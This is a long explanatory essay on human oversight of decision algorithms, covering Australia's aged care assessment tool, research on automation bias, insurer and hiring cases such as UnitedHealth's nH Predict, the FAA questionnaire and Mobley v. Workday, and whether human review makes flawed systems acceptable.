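Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on aged care, proposed the most direct remedy, a bill that would let qualified assessors change the algorithm's result when they judged it clinically wrong. It would also require decision notices to explain how the tool had been used, and give people assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believed their result was wrong. The Australian Greens, who co-sponsored the bill, announced in *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) that the Senate had passed it on 2 July 2026. The governing Labor party opposed it. The bill then stalled, and Aged Care Insite reported that the House of Representatives had rejected it.

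Aged Care Insite describes the bill as allowing an override where the tool has "under‑identified" a person's needs or priority. If assessors could only move people up, every override of a funding level would increase spending, and nothing would be saved by moving down people the tool had placed too high. The bill could still be right, since too little care is usually the more dangerous error, but it would not address the government's concern about limited funds.

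The government offered narrower changes. One of those listed in June is that errors in an assessment can now be corrected (Egan 2026, *Human oversight not part of IAT review*). Previously, a delegate who found an error had 42 days from the original decision to request a correction. The change helps if an assessor has recorded that a man can climb stairs when he cannot, but not if the answers are accurate and the level is wrong. An assessor who disagrees with the level may be tempted to shade the answers until the software gives a better one, as the nurse in the hospital example could do with a second oxygen reading.

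Even an accurate assessment can mislead when someone has motor neurone disease, which progressively destroys the nerves that control movement. They may manage fairly well on the day of the visit and need far more help soon afterwards. Liao reports that the tool repeatedly failed to identify rapidly deteriorating cases as urgent, and that on 3 June the government announced a priority assessment pathway for people with the disease. The new rule is sensible but covers only one diagnosis, so a person with another fast-moving illness still depends on someone noticing and having the authority to act.

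The government then added an escalation pathway for complex cases where the funding result does not seem to match the person's needs. Assessors can change what they enter, but the algorithm still produces the binding level. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called the pathway "a sensible approach" but wanted more detail, including about how people could appeal.

Ministers have moved further under pressure. Health Minister Mark Butler's three-month review of the tool, announced in June, left out human oversight. By early July, as Ruston's bill was passing the Senate, Aged Care Minister Sam Rae was promising that the government would design its own form of oversight (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). The government now expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. The route's effect will depend largely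 on whether the person hearing a case can replace the level or only send the case back for fresh answers.

The Ombudsman recommended legislation that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to its escalation process.

An independent review of the classification and priority mechanisms is also under way, with a report due in Parliament in the first half of 2027. The reviewers could supply the missing evidence by comparing the algorithm's levels with careful clinical judgements of the same people. They might also find faults that overrides would not fix. As Yesil Science points out, letting clinicians override the algorithm does not repair the scoring that misclassified people.

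### How the advice became binding

During the tool's development, its output was advisory and assessors could override it. Officials told the Senate hearing that developers began prototyping in 2020, and that in 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small "living lab" trial in which assessors practised on actors playing older people. Assessors valued the free-text boxes during this period.

Taylor Fry, the consultancy that examined the 2023 data, still assumed that a person might make the final decision. It assessed the data mainly for a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without directly determining funding. It did not examine whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker, which it considered out of scope. It understood that the department would test the model substantially before using it, and that the results would help determine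 how much responsibility a person kept. It also thought it prudent to run such a system for a period with no direct effect on funding.

The department gathered a further 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, when assessors under the old programme still had discretion. Comparing the algorithm's levels with those the assessors chose that year would have been a good way to test whether their discretion could be safely removed. The department cites no such comparison in its talking points. It answers a question there about removing clinical judgement by giving the number of trial assessments, praising the assessors' skill and promising to monitor the results.

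It is less clear who decided to remove the override, or when. The Medical Republic says the decision was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. But in the exchange it reports, Pugh tied that budget to the choice of an algorithm, and said only that the decision to remove the override was "made by government". Senators were not given a name, and United did not name the person who moved its crew to Flight 3411 either.

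Assessors expected to keep the power to override. Liao notes that early departmental guidance had promised it. HelloCare (2026) reports that Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, saw the final system as a fundamental betrayal of what the group had meant to build.

The Aged Care Rules 2025 then made the algorithm's output a legal constraint on delegates. The Act requires delegates to classify people by the criteria in the Rules, and the department interpreted those criteria as ruling out any ongoing level that differed from the IAT result. Officials were still working out the consequences weeks before the launch. Their October emails include draft scenarios for the guidance, and one official warned that draft instructions "still run into the authority issue".

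On 31 October 2025, the day before Support at Home began, the department issued a new version of the assessment manual. Under it, assessors could override the tool only to recommend residential care or a short-term pathway, such as restorative or end-of-life care. They could not move someone from level 3 to level 4. The department presented this as a clarification based on "clear legal guidance".

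The override function stayed in the software and still prompted assessors for a reason when they used it. From 1 November the department monitored overrides and raised any outside the guidance with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts. It promised a "supportive and educational approach" while people adjusted. Even so, an assessor who moved a client up a level would have created a problem for their employer, which depended on the department for its contract.

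## When staff may override but rarely do

Australia's health department told assessors that they could not change a funding level. Many other organisations let staff override the system's outcome, but staff rarely do. The remedy depends on the cause. A reviewer who trusts the software too much needs different help from one who doubts it but has too many other cases waiting.

### Automation bias

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that compared people doing the same monitoring task with and without a computer's help. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reported the results, and *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the design. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and pressed buttons when a gauge went into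 the red or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. There were 100 such events.

Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and students with the aid missed 41 per cent of these, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. The aid also made six recommendations that the instruments contradicted, and students followed these 65 per cent of the time. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none.

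The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. An organisation that looked only at the total would be right to keep the aid, but might never notice that people had become much worse at catching the events it missed.

The students who made the most errors seem to have stopped checking the gauges and the map because they felt the aid was responsible for that. They tended to agree that it let them off-load responsibility for both. Blind faith in the aid does not explain the results very well, because the students guessed that it was about 81 per cent reliable when it was actually 94 per cent reliable.

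Students in a laboratory have little to lose, but pilots have made similar mistakes in simulators. Aviation Today describes a trial in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. Afterwards the pilots said the warning alone would not justify a shutdown. Adding a second person may not help much either. In another of Skitka's experiments, two-person crews made about as many errors as people working alone, which is a concern for any organisation that relies on a second signature.

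*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes a weak form, in which people never look at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they see it and follow the machine anyway. In the hospital example, a duty doctor who doesn't open Mrs Ortega's notes shows the weak form. A doctor who reads about the breathing tube and still gives Mr Hale the bed, assuming the software knows better, shows the strong form. Showing the notes beside the ranking might help the first doctor but would do little for the second.

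Experience gives only limited protection against over-reliance on automation. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed earlier research and found complacency in experts as well as novices, which simple practice did not eliminate. TechDispatch describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among radiologists at every level of experience. Many studies now examine automation bias outside aviation. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies. A later section describes how recruiters respond to AI advice.

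### Changing the wrong cases

People can intervene often and still not correct much. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American pupils had scored on a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each pupil, such as family background and favourite subject, and a recommended prediction from either a statistical model or another person. Some had to accept the recommendation, and others could change it. Participants earned more for accurate predictions but received no feedback on their performance.

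Those who could change the recommendation did so 63 per cent of the time. Their final predictions were slightly worse, off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 when the recommendation stood. They changed 64 per cent of the recommendations with smaller errors but only 60 per cent of the quarter with the largest errors, where changes would have helped most. The changes they made to that quarter were also smaller. This pattern was the same whether the recommendation came from the model or from a person.

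The differences are small, and the design explains some of them. Participants saw the same nine facts as the model, so if a pupil with an unpromising profile did brilliantly on the test, they had no better way than the model to find out. A nurse who knows that a colleague has gone home sick is in a much stronger position. Sele and Chugunova note that the results may depend on the reviewers' expertise and information.

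A field experiment with experienced staff gave a more encouraging result. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports on a selective American university where admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each of 19,545 applications. The researchers trained two models on slightly different years of past decisions. The models were similarly accurate but gave different scores to 73 per cent of applicants, and the researchers chose at random which score the officers saw.

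If the officers had been deferring to the score, applicants would have done noticeably better when the officers saw the higher of the two. Their admission rate rose by only 0.42 percentage points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The experiment rules out an average effect much larger than one percentage point. Only about 4 per cent of these applicants got in, though, so even a one-point increase would improve their chances by about a quarter.

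The officers also had essays and recommendation letters to read, and the university presented the score as a rough guide with no cut-off. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether officers mostly ignored the score or used it sensibly while discounting small differences. They also could not tell whether the officers corrected any errors, since admissions decisions have no agreed right answer. Still, the experiment is good evidence that experts do not automatically defer to a score.

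### Lack of time and information

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that mistakes caused by an unreasonable workload should not count as automation bias. The distinction matters because training people to be sceptical is pointless if they have no time to check the system's output. A lawsuit against the American health insurer Cigna concerns an extreme example. According to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, the complaint alleges that a system called PxDx let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. If that is true, the doctors cannot have read the files, whether or not they trusted the software.

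From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm in Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were allowed to change a person's group, but TechDispatch reports that they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. The system also presented its results in a way that made it hard to judge whether a result suited the client.

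Reviewers need either a fact the system lacks or a way to see that it has misused a fact. In the Basque Country, police and judges use a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. According to TechDispatch, many had too little training to interpret the scores, and some followed the tool's recommendations without evaluating them critically. An officer may know a lot about a couple but be unable to tell whether the score already reflects it.

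Showing staff an explanation for a recommendation can make their decisions worse. TechDispatch describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. When a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation, the clinicians chose significantly less accurately. A plausible explanation is persuasive whether or not the recommendation is right. The clinicians needed something to check the recommendation against, such as how the patient had responded to an earlier drug.

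### Fear of blame

TechDispatch notes that staff may hesitate to override a system because of the consequences if it turns out to have been right. Overriding is riskier for them than accepting the outcome, because an override usually leaves a record of who made it and why, while acceptance leaves little for anyone to question.

However, staff who follow the system may still be blamed when it fails. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a human operator who absorbs this blame a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In Elish's comparison, which TechDispatch quotes, the operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame.

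In one such case, Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man because a facial recognition system had matched him incorrectly. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reports that all three companies behind the system blamed the officers for how they had investigated. So did the police chief, who said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and he and the vendors had chosen to deploy it.

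The detective had a job to do and did it badly, as Green accepts. But Elish argues that someone who spends a few minutes with a faulty result can end up with more of the blame than the people who spent months deciding to buy the system.

An operator can get into trouble for overriding the system or for failing to. Overriding is the greater risk, because a supervisor may question it the same week, while most wrong acceptances never come to light. An operator who wants to avoid trouble will accept the system's result and hope not to be one of the few whose mistakes are discovered.

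### Managers' targets

Managers can discourage overrides without changing anyone's formal powers. At some Polish job centres, according to TechDispatch, local managers discouraged or prohibited staff from changing the group an algorithm had assigned to a jobseeker, because the managers feared scrutiny from above. In Robodebt, the Australian debt scheme, staff were formally responsible for checking the automated notices, but many processed them without properly reviewing them because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

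A dispute over care for older Americans shows how a target can affect a tool that is officially only advisory. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the government's own Medicare cover. It uses a tool called nH Predict, built by naviHealth, a subsidiary it bought for roughly $2.5 billion, to forecast how long patients will need rehabilitation after an illness or injury. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, explains that the tool compares each new patient with a database of about six million others to estimate the number of days.

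UnitedHealth denies that the tool determines coverage. But Potter reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the forecast. Employees who missed the target risked discipline, regardless of what the patient's doctor advised.

One per cent of a 20-day forecast is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, employees had practically no discretion. If it applied to an average, an employee who allowed one patient an extra week would have had to take those seven days from other patients. The company's denial is compatible with the reported target, because people may have made every decision while having a strong personal reason to arrive at the tool's number.

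The lawsuit against UnitedHealth began in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who had fractured his leg and ankle. His plan paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation before the algorithm, according to the complaint, determined that his rehabilitation was complete. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Payerchin (2023) reported in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* that the class action could involve thousands of people in 21 states.

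The complaint alleges that about 90 per cent of appeals against these denials succeeded, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Many accounts of the case report the first figure as nH Predict's error rate. On the complaint's numbers, out of 10,000 patients who lost their cover, 20 would appeal and 18 would win. Those numbers don't show how many of the other 9,980 should have kept it.

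Appeals also succeed often elsewhere in Medicare Advantage. Insurers in the programme denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed against about 12 per cent of the denials and won more than 80 per cent of those appeals. A high success rate therefore does not show that this algorithm is unusually bad, but it does suggest that a second review often changes the decision, even though the first reviewer was already supposed to examine the case properly. Some appeals may have succeeded because of new medical evidence, though.

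By late September 2026 the lawsuit had survived a major legal challenge and forced UnitedHealth to hand over internal information, according to Potter. The allegations remain unproven. Humana, another large Medicare Advantage insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar class action. If the UnitedHealth case produces records of how employees responded to the 1 per cent target, those records would be more informative than the appeal figures, because they could show whether anyone wanted to extend a stay but decided not to.

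### Lost skill

Even a reviewer with plenty of time and a supportive manager may no longer know how to do the work. Green cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* for the warning that people's skills can deteriorate once a machine does part of their job. The paper also points out that organisations install an automatic system because it does a job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. The operator is also left with the tasks that were too hard to automate.

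In home care, a nurse who spent years setting clients' hours in Arkansas would probably notice when the formula gave a strange answer. An assessor who started after the formula replaced nurses' judgment has never set anyone's hours, so has less to compare the answer with. If an agency restored the power to override after enough staff turnover, it could find that few people felt able to use it.

The design of the software can speed up this loss of skill. Prisons in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to predict whether an inmate will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes a simple screen with one button to confirm the system's assessment and another to modify it. Staff see the assessment first and never have to record a judgement of their own, so they get practice at agreeing or disagreeing with it but not at assessing an inmate from scratch.

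Skill loss is harder to demonstrate as a cause than automation bias, because skills fade over years and most experiments last an afternoon. It is also easy to confuse with inexperience. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study in which experienced pilots, who presumably still knew how to fly, were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had not flagged.

### What a high acceptance rate shows

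People who use RisCanvi agree with it 96.8 per cent of the time, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. The system's positive predictive value is only 18 per cent, so fewer than one in five of the inmates it flags go on to reoffend. Together, these figures seem to show that staff are accepting bad predictions.

Staff may be deferring to the software, but the numbers don't establish it. If most inmates are plainly low-risk, staff and software will agree about most of them without any deference. Decisions about the flagged inmates are harder to interpret. Perhaps nobody could have told in advance which of them would reoffend, in which case a careful official with no better information would also have left the flags in place. Staff don't record their own judgment before they see the software's result, so there is no way to know how often they would have reached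 the same answer alone.

A small invented example shows how little the rate reveals. Suppose that a system gets 95 cases right out of every 100:

| Reviewer | Outcomes accepted | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|
| Finds and corrects all five errors | 95 | 0 |
| Overrides five cases at random | 95 | 9 or 10 |
| Accepts everything | 100 | 5 |

The first two reviewers have the same acceptance rate, but the second does more damage than the one who never intervenes. A low acceptance rate is no more reassuring than a high one. The Zurich participants changed most of the recommendations and made the predictions worse. A more useful measure is whether reviewers intervene more often when the system is wrong, and a later section explains how to test this.

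### Whether a human reviewer makes a bad system acceptable

Green surveyed 41 laws, policies and guidance documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that nearly all assume people can do this job, and that most of the research suggests they can't. People follow bad recommendations and reject good ones. American judges often depart from the scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. They frequently do so to detain someone the scoring tool would release, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

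His second criticism is that the requirement also does harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to use. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had serious doubts about COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The court still allowed judges to consult the scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score that must not change any sentences can't improve sentencing, and there is then no reason to consult it.

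Human oversight also lets an agency promote an algorithm while playing down its influence. Green gives the example of Austria's employment service, which praised its algorithm as objective and precise but called it a mere "second opinion" when people objected. An agency can credit the algorithm for good results and blame bad ones on the caseworker who was supposed to check it. A policy that requires this kind of oversight makes the caseworker what Elish calls a crumple zone.

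He wants agencies to justify each system in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that any human oversight they promise will work, and to get public approval. He doesn't propose removing the people, but if officials would not trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, he thinks they should improve it or stop using it.

One reply is that Green and Elish have shown that bad oversight is common, not that oversight cannot work. TechDispatch lists four things that effective reviewers need: a way to intervene, relevant information, the freedom to disagree and a commitment to the purpose of the review. The Polish advisers lacked at least two of these, and doctors who decide one claim per second would lack nearly all of them. Failures under such conditions are weak evidence of what a well-supported reviewer could do.

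Lee and colleagues cite two studies that give some direct evidence that people can also catch errors. Both looked at child-welfare workers who decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In one, workers were less likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. In the other, workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reduced the gap between Black and white children's rates of referral for investigation from 20 per cent under the algorithm alone to 9 per cent.

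Green acknowledges the first of these studies and says it is an open question how far better design could improve oversight. He remains doubtful because checking a prediction can be harder than making one, especially if the system is more accurate than the person checking it. This argument is persuasive when the reviewer and the system have the same facts, as in Zurich, but weaker when the reviewer knows something the system doesn't. Green says designers should then add the missing factor, but they cannot foresee every one, as with the nurse who went home sick.

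So the reply refutes the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but not most of Green's practical case. Good results from child-welfare workers don't show whether a benefits agency's reviewers, who have their own caseloads and targets, catch any errors. An agency that uses human review to justify a doubtful system should have evidence that its own staff catch the system's errors.

The reply also only partly answers Elish. Under better conditions, operators would have fewer failures to take the blame for. But Green points out that even reliable oversight could let senior officials avoid responsibility for choosing a poor system. Even if Detroit had given its detective more time and better training, the police chief would still have had to answer for buying a tool he knew was nearly always wrong.

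## When software rejects before anyone looks: screening job applicants

The prison staff in Catalonia may have agreed with their software too readily, but they saw each assessment before confirming it. Recruiters often see only a small share of the applications that arrive. At a large employer, software can reject most applicants before anyone opens their applications, so recruiters never see those rejections and can't overrule them.

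### From application to shortlist

Suppose a hospital advertises for a ward administrator and 1,000 people apply. Their applications go into an applicant tracking system, software that stores them and moves them from one stage of recruitment to the next. The system usually begins with knock-out questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the country, and rejects anyone who gives a disqualifying answer.

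Filters then search the form and the résumé for things the employer requires, like a degree or the name of a scheduling program, and can also search for things it won't accept. *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), a study from Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, calls these affirmative and negative criteria, and gives a criminal conviction as a common example of a negative one.

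Knock-out questions and filters are both rules. The software then scores each remaining applicant on factors such as years of experience and how many relevant keywords the résumé contains. Newer products may use a language model to compare the whole résumé with the job description, so an applicant who wrote "rostering" won't necessarily rank below one who wrote "scheduling".

A score still needs a cut-off, and the recruiter's workload often determines where it falls. If she has one afternoon for a vacancy, she may open only the top 50 applications. The ranking is officially advisory, but it then has the same effect as a binding rule for applicants below 50th place.

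### Reading 50 applications out of 1,000

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 applicants would do the job well. With invented figures, the screening might go like this:

| Stage | Applications left | Strong applicants left |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,000 | 100 |
| After the knock-out questions | 700 | 85 |
| After the keyword filters | 400 | 60 |
| Above the cut-off | 50 | 30 |

Even a perfect recruiter at the hospital could correct only the mistakes in her own pile. She would recognise all 30 strong applicants there and turn down the other 20, but the remaining 70 strong applicants are among the 950 whose applications she never opens. Better training or more time per résumé would not help those 70.

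She also has good reason to think the software works well. Sixty per cent of the applicants it showed her were strong, compared with about 10 per cent of all applicants. An auditor who checked only her decisions would find that she rejected 40 per cent of the software's choices, and might conclude that human review was working. To find the strong applicants the software missed, someone has to read applications it rejected. A random 50 of those 950 would include about four strong ones. A later section explains how to take such a sample.

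The hospital may not mind losing the 70 strong applicants, because it has one job to fill and 30 others to choose from. The rejected applicants bear most of the harm, which grows if other employers wrongly reject the same people. Suppose ten hospitals each miss 70 per cent of strong applicants. If their mistakes were unrelated, a strong applicant who applied to all ten would have less than a 3 per cent chance of missing every shortlist. If all ten used the same software with the same settings and ranked her against similar competitors, that chance would be close to 70 per cent.

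### Employers who doubt their own filters

In January and February 2020, Fuller and colleagues surveyed 2,275 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. A few months later they surveyed 8,720 people who were, or had recently been, out of work or working fewer hours than they wanted. Among employers that used software to filter or rank candidates, 88 per cent thought their process screened out people who could do a high-skilled job but did not match the criteria exactly. For middle-skilled jobs the figure was 94 per cent.

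Almost half of the employers that Fuller and colleagues surveyed filtered out middle-skilled candidates who had been out of work for more than six months. The filter rejects these candidates whether the reason was a difficult pregnancy, a dying parent or a spouse's military posting. They note that a recruiter will never see the application, even if it meets every other requirement.

Job requirements also accumulate. For middle-skilled jobs, 72 per cent of employers reused an old posting or changed it only slightly, so they added new requirements to the old ones. A hospital could end up requiring a combination of skills that no manager deliberately chose.

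These percentages record what executives believed, and they include people who answered "sometimes". They don't show how many qualified applicants an employer loses, because nobody in the study assessed the rejected ones. Some press coverage went further and reported that software was mistakenly rejecting millions of viable candidates. ERE's *Are Evil ATS Robots Secretly Eating People's Resumes?*, a reply from the recruiting trade press, objected that such headlines missed what employers were doing. The objection is fair, since people at the company set the six-month limit and could remove it.

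The survey is also nearly seven years old, and screening has changed since. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), numerous surveys have found that more than 80 per cent of American employers use AI tools in hiring. There is less evidence about which applicants the current tools wrongly reject.

Language models may introduce errors of their own. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) found that models tended to prefer résumés they had written to comparable ones written by people. In their simulations of 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. The simulations can't show how often this happens at real companies, but they suggest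 that replacing a keyword filter with a language model may change which good applicants are rejected, without anyone at the company noticing.

### The air traffic controllers' questionnaire

The same thing can happen without AI. Until 2014 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recruited many of its air traffic controllers from colleges in its Collegiate Training Initiative. Graduates who passed an aptitude test, the AT-SAT, went onto a list of qualified applicants and had preference in hiring. In February 2014 the agency replaced this with a single nationwide competition, in which applicants had to pass a 62-question biographical questionnaire before they could take the aptitude test. Graduates who had already passed the aptitude test had to reapply and take the questionnaire too.

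The scoring looked odd. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Reaches $68.8 Million Settlement in DEI-Related Hiring Lawsuit*, gives some of the points as the graduates who later sued described them:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Lowest high school grade was in science | 15 |
| Not employed in the previous three years | 10 |
| Holds a pilot certificate | 2 |
| Holds a control tower operator rating | 0 |

The plaintiffs got the scoring key from the government during the lawsuit, according to Legal Newsline's *FAA still fighting lawsuit over test that rewarded bad science grades*. The plaintiffs say that fewer than 14 per cent of about 4,000 college graduates passed. Fix FAA, a site campaigning against the agency's hiring, has a page called *What is the FAA?* that attributes to the FAA a figure of 2,800 passes among 28,000 applicants of all kinds, or 10 per cent. If both figures are right, people who had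 studied air traffic control at college did only slightly better than applicants as a whole.

Andrew Brigida, one of the graduates who failed, said he had a perfect score on the aptitude test. Another applicant, Brittany Powers, was an honours student who had wanted the job since she was a teenager. AviationPros reported in *FAA's Shift In Hiring Air Traffic Controllers Raises Concerns* (2014) that the FAA turned her down solely because of her answers to the questionnaire.

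The old process included an interview and a review of applicant lists by a panel of managers who knew the facilities. The FAA abolished both (Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, *While FAA Took Steps Intended to Improve Its Controller Hiring Process*, 2017), so a manager who noticed Brigida's aptitude score had no step at which to use it. An interview held after the questionnaire would not have helped Brigida, because he would not have reached it.

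The FAA made the change after its yearly internal reviews from 2007 to 2013 found potential barriers to women and minorities. In 2012 outside consultants found such barriers at four of the seven points where the FAA made decisions about applicants, including the aptitude test and the panel. A second firm then recommended a simpler, centralised process with the same minimum qualifications for everyone. The FAA called the panels subjective and inefficient. It also argued in court that the aptitude test did little to separate applicants because more than 95 per cent of them passed. It told the auditors that diversity was an important factor but not the primary one, and that better selection tools were equally important.

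These are respectable arguments for changing the process, and abolishing the panel may well have reduced favouritism. But they don't justify giving applicants more credit for a poor science grade than for a pilot certificate. An odd question can still predict performance, but an employer needs evidence that it does before using it to reject people.

Whether the FAA had that evidence is disputed. An opinion piece in The Hill quotes the agency's claim that "years of extensive research" had validated the questionnaire. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General did not assess its validity, and said nobody would know how well it worked until the new recruits became fully certified, which could take years. The FAA revised the questionnaire for its next round in March 2015, after trying it on more than 1,700 working controllers to match the questions more closely to job performance.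 The test was sensible, but it could not help people who had already failed the first version.

The FAA also told its auditors that 58 per cent of new hires in 2014–15 were graduates of the college programme, up from 53 per cent over the previous ten years. These figures are good evidence that the agency didn't shut the colleges out. They don't show that the questionnaire picked the right graduates, because the agency could have hired plenty of graduates while rejecting the best of them.

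In July 2016, before the courts intervened, Congress barred the FAA from using the questionnaire on experienced controllers, eligible veterans and graduates recommended by their colleges. It also told the agency to let people from those groups who had failed in 2014 apply again, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brigida v. United States Department of Transportation*. They had waited more than two years for another chance, and got it only because Congress acted. The FAA had dropped the questionnaire altogether by 2018.

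Brigida sued in December 2015. He and the other plaintiffs alleged that the FAA threw out their qualifications to change the racial mix of applicants and designed an invalid questionnaire to benefit African American applicants at others' expense. The FAA denied wrongdoing. In February 2022 a judge let the case proceed as a class action for graduates who were not African American and had failed the questionnaire.

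On 30 November 2026 the two sides told the court that they had reached a settlement, which the court still has to approve. Ryan cites a New York Post report that a draft settlement was worth $68.8 million, with at least $57 million going to more than 1,000 plaintiffs. A settlement is not a finding of discrimination, and the plaintiffs' account of the agency's motives remains an allegation. The objection to the procedure does not depend on those motives, because a rejection by a questionnaire written with the best intentions would have been just as final for Brigida.

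### What recruiters do with the applications they see

The applicants who do reach a recruiter often come with a recommendation from the software. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a University of Washington experiment in which 528 people recruited online chose candidates for 16 occupations. The candidates were equally qualified, and their names and affiliations suggested they were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Some participants worked alone, while others saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was neutral or biased to varying degrees.

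People who worked alone or with the neutral system chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, they favoured that group too, in up to 90 per cent of cases when the bias was severe. Some participants followed the bias even though they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made participants 13 per cent more likely to choose a candidate who went against racial stereotypes about the job.

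Most of the participants' individual choices were defensible, because a recruiter choosing between two equally good candidates can follow the software's suggestion without misjudging either. The discrimination shows only across many choices, so someone reading one set of résumés can't see it. Whoever holds the figures for all the vacancies should therefore check for it. Real recruiters might resist the software's suggestions more than these participants did, since real candidates differ. The university admissions officers in the previous section did not simply follow the score they saw, but they also had essays and recommendation letters to read.

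In an earlier experiment, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants from their résumés. The applicants had taken a skills test, so he could check the recruiters' answers. He randomly assigned the recruiters to use a better AI system, a worse one, or none.

Recruiters with the worse system judged applicants more accurately than those with the better one. They spent longer on each résumé, were less likely to accept the system's recommendation automatically, and got better at working with it over time. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference. Recruiters with the better system put in less effort and so missed errors they could have caught.

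Dell'Acqua tested only one task, and software accurate enough to need little checking could still outperform an attentive recruiter using poor software, so his result is not a reason to buy bad software. It matters more to an employer that upgrades its software and assumes recruiters will keep checking as carefully as before. The upgrade may remove some errors but also make recruiters less attentive, so that they miss the remaining errors they used to catch. The employer can find out only by measuring recruiters' accuracy again after the upgrade.

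### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley says that software repeatedly rejected his job applications before employers considered him. He is a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, according to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reports that Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software and blames the software for keeping him out of all of them. In 2023 he sued Workday in a federal court in California.

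Mobley's main claim is disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to. Workday was not the employer for any of the jobs, but Mobley argues that it acted as the employers' agent because they had handed part of their screening to its software. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported that theory, and Judge Rita Lin let it go ahead in 2024.

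Workday calls the claims false. In a statement to Reuters, whose report Claims Journal reprinted, the company said its tools do not make hiring decisions and look only at qualifications, not traits such as race, age or disability. It also said it tests the tools rigorously for harm to protected groups.

Both sides' descriptions of the software could be accurate. Some employers can switch the AI features on or off, according to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. If an employer switches the ranking on and its recruiters read only the top 50 applications, Workday has made a recommendation, but the 51st applicant is still rejected because of it. Records of which applications a person opened would be better evidence of who decided than either side's description of the software.

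A tool can also disadvantage a group without using the protected trait. The plaintiffs say Workday's software can screen people out through "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in employment. Almost half of the employers in *Hidden Workers* used such gaps as a filter. If illness had caused the gap, the filter would still harm the applicant even if the software ignored disability itself.

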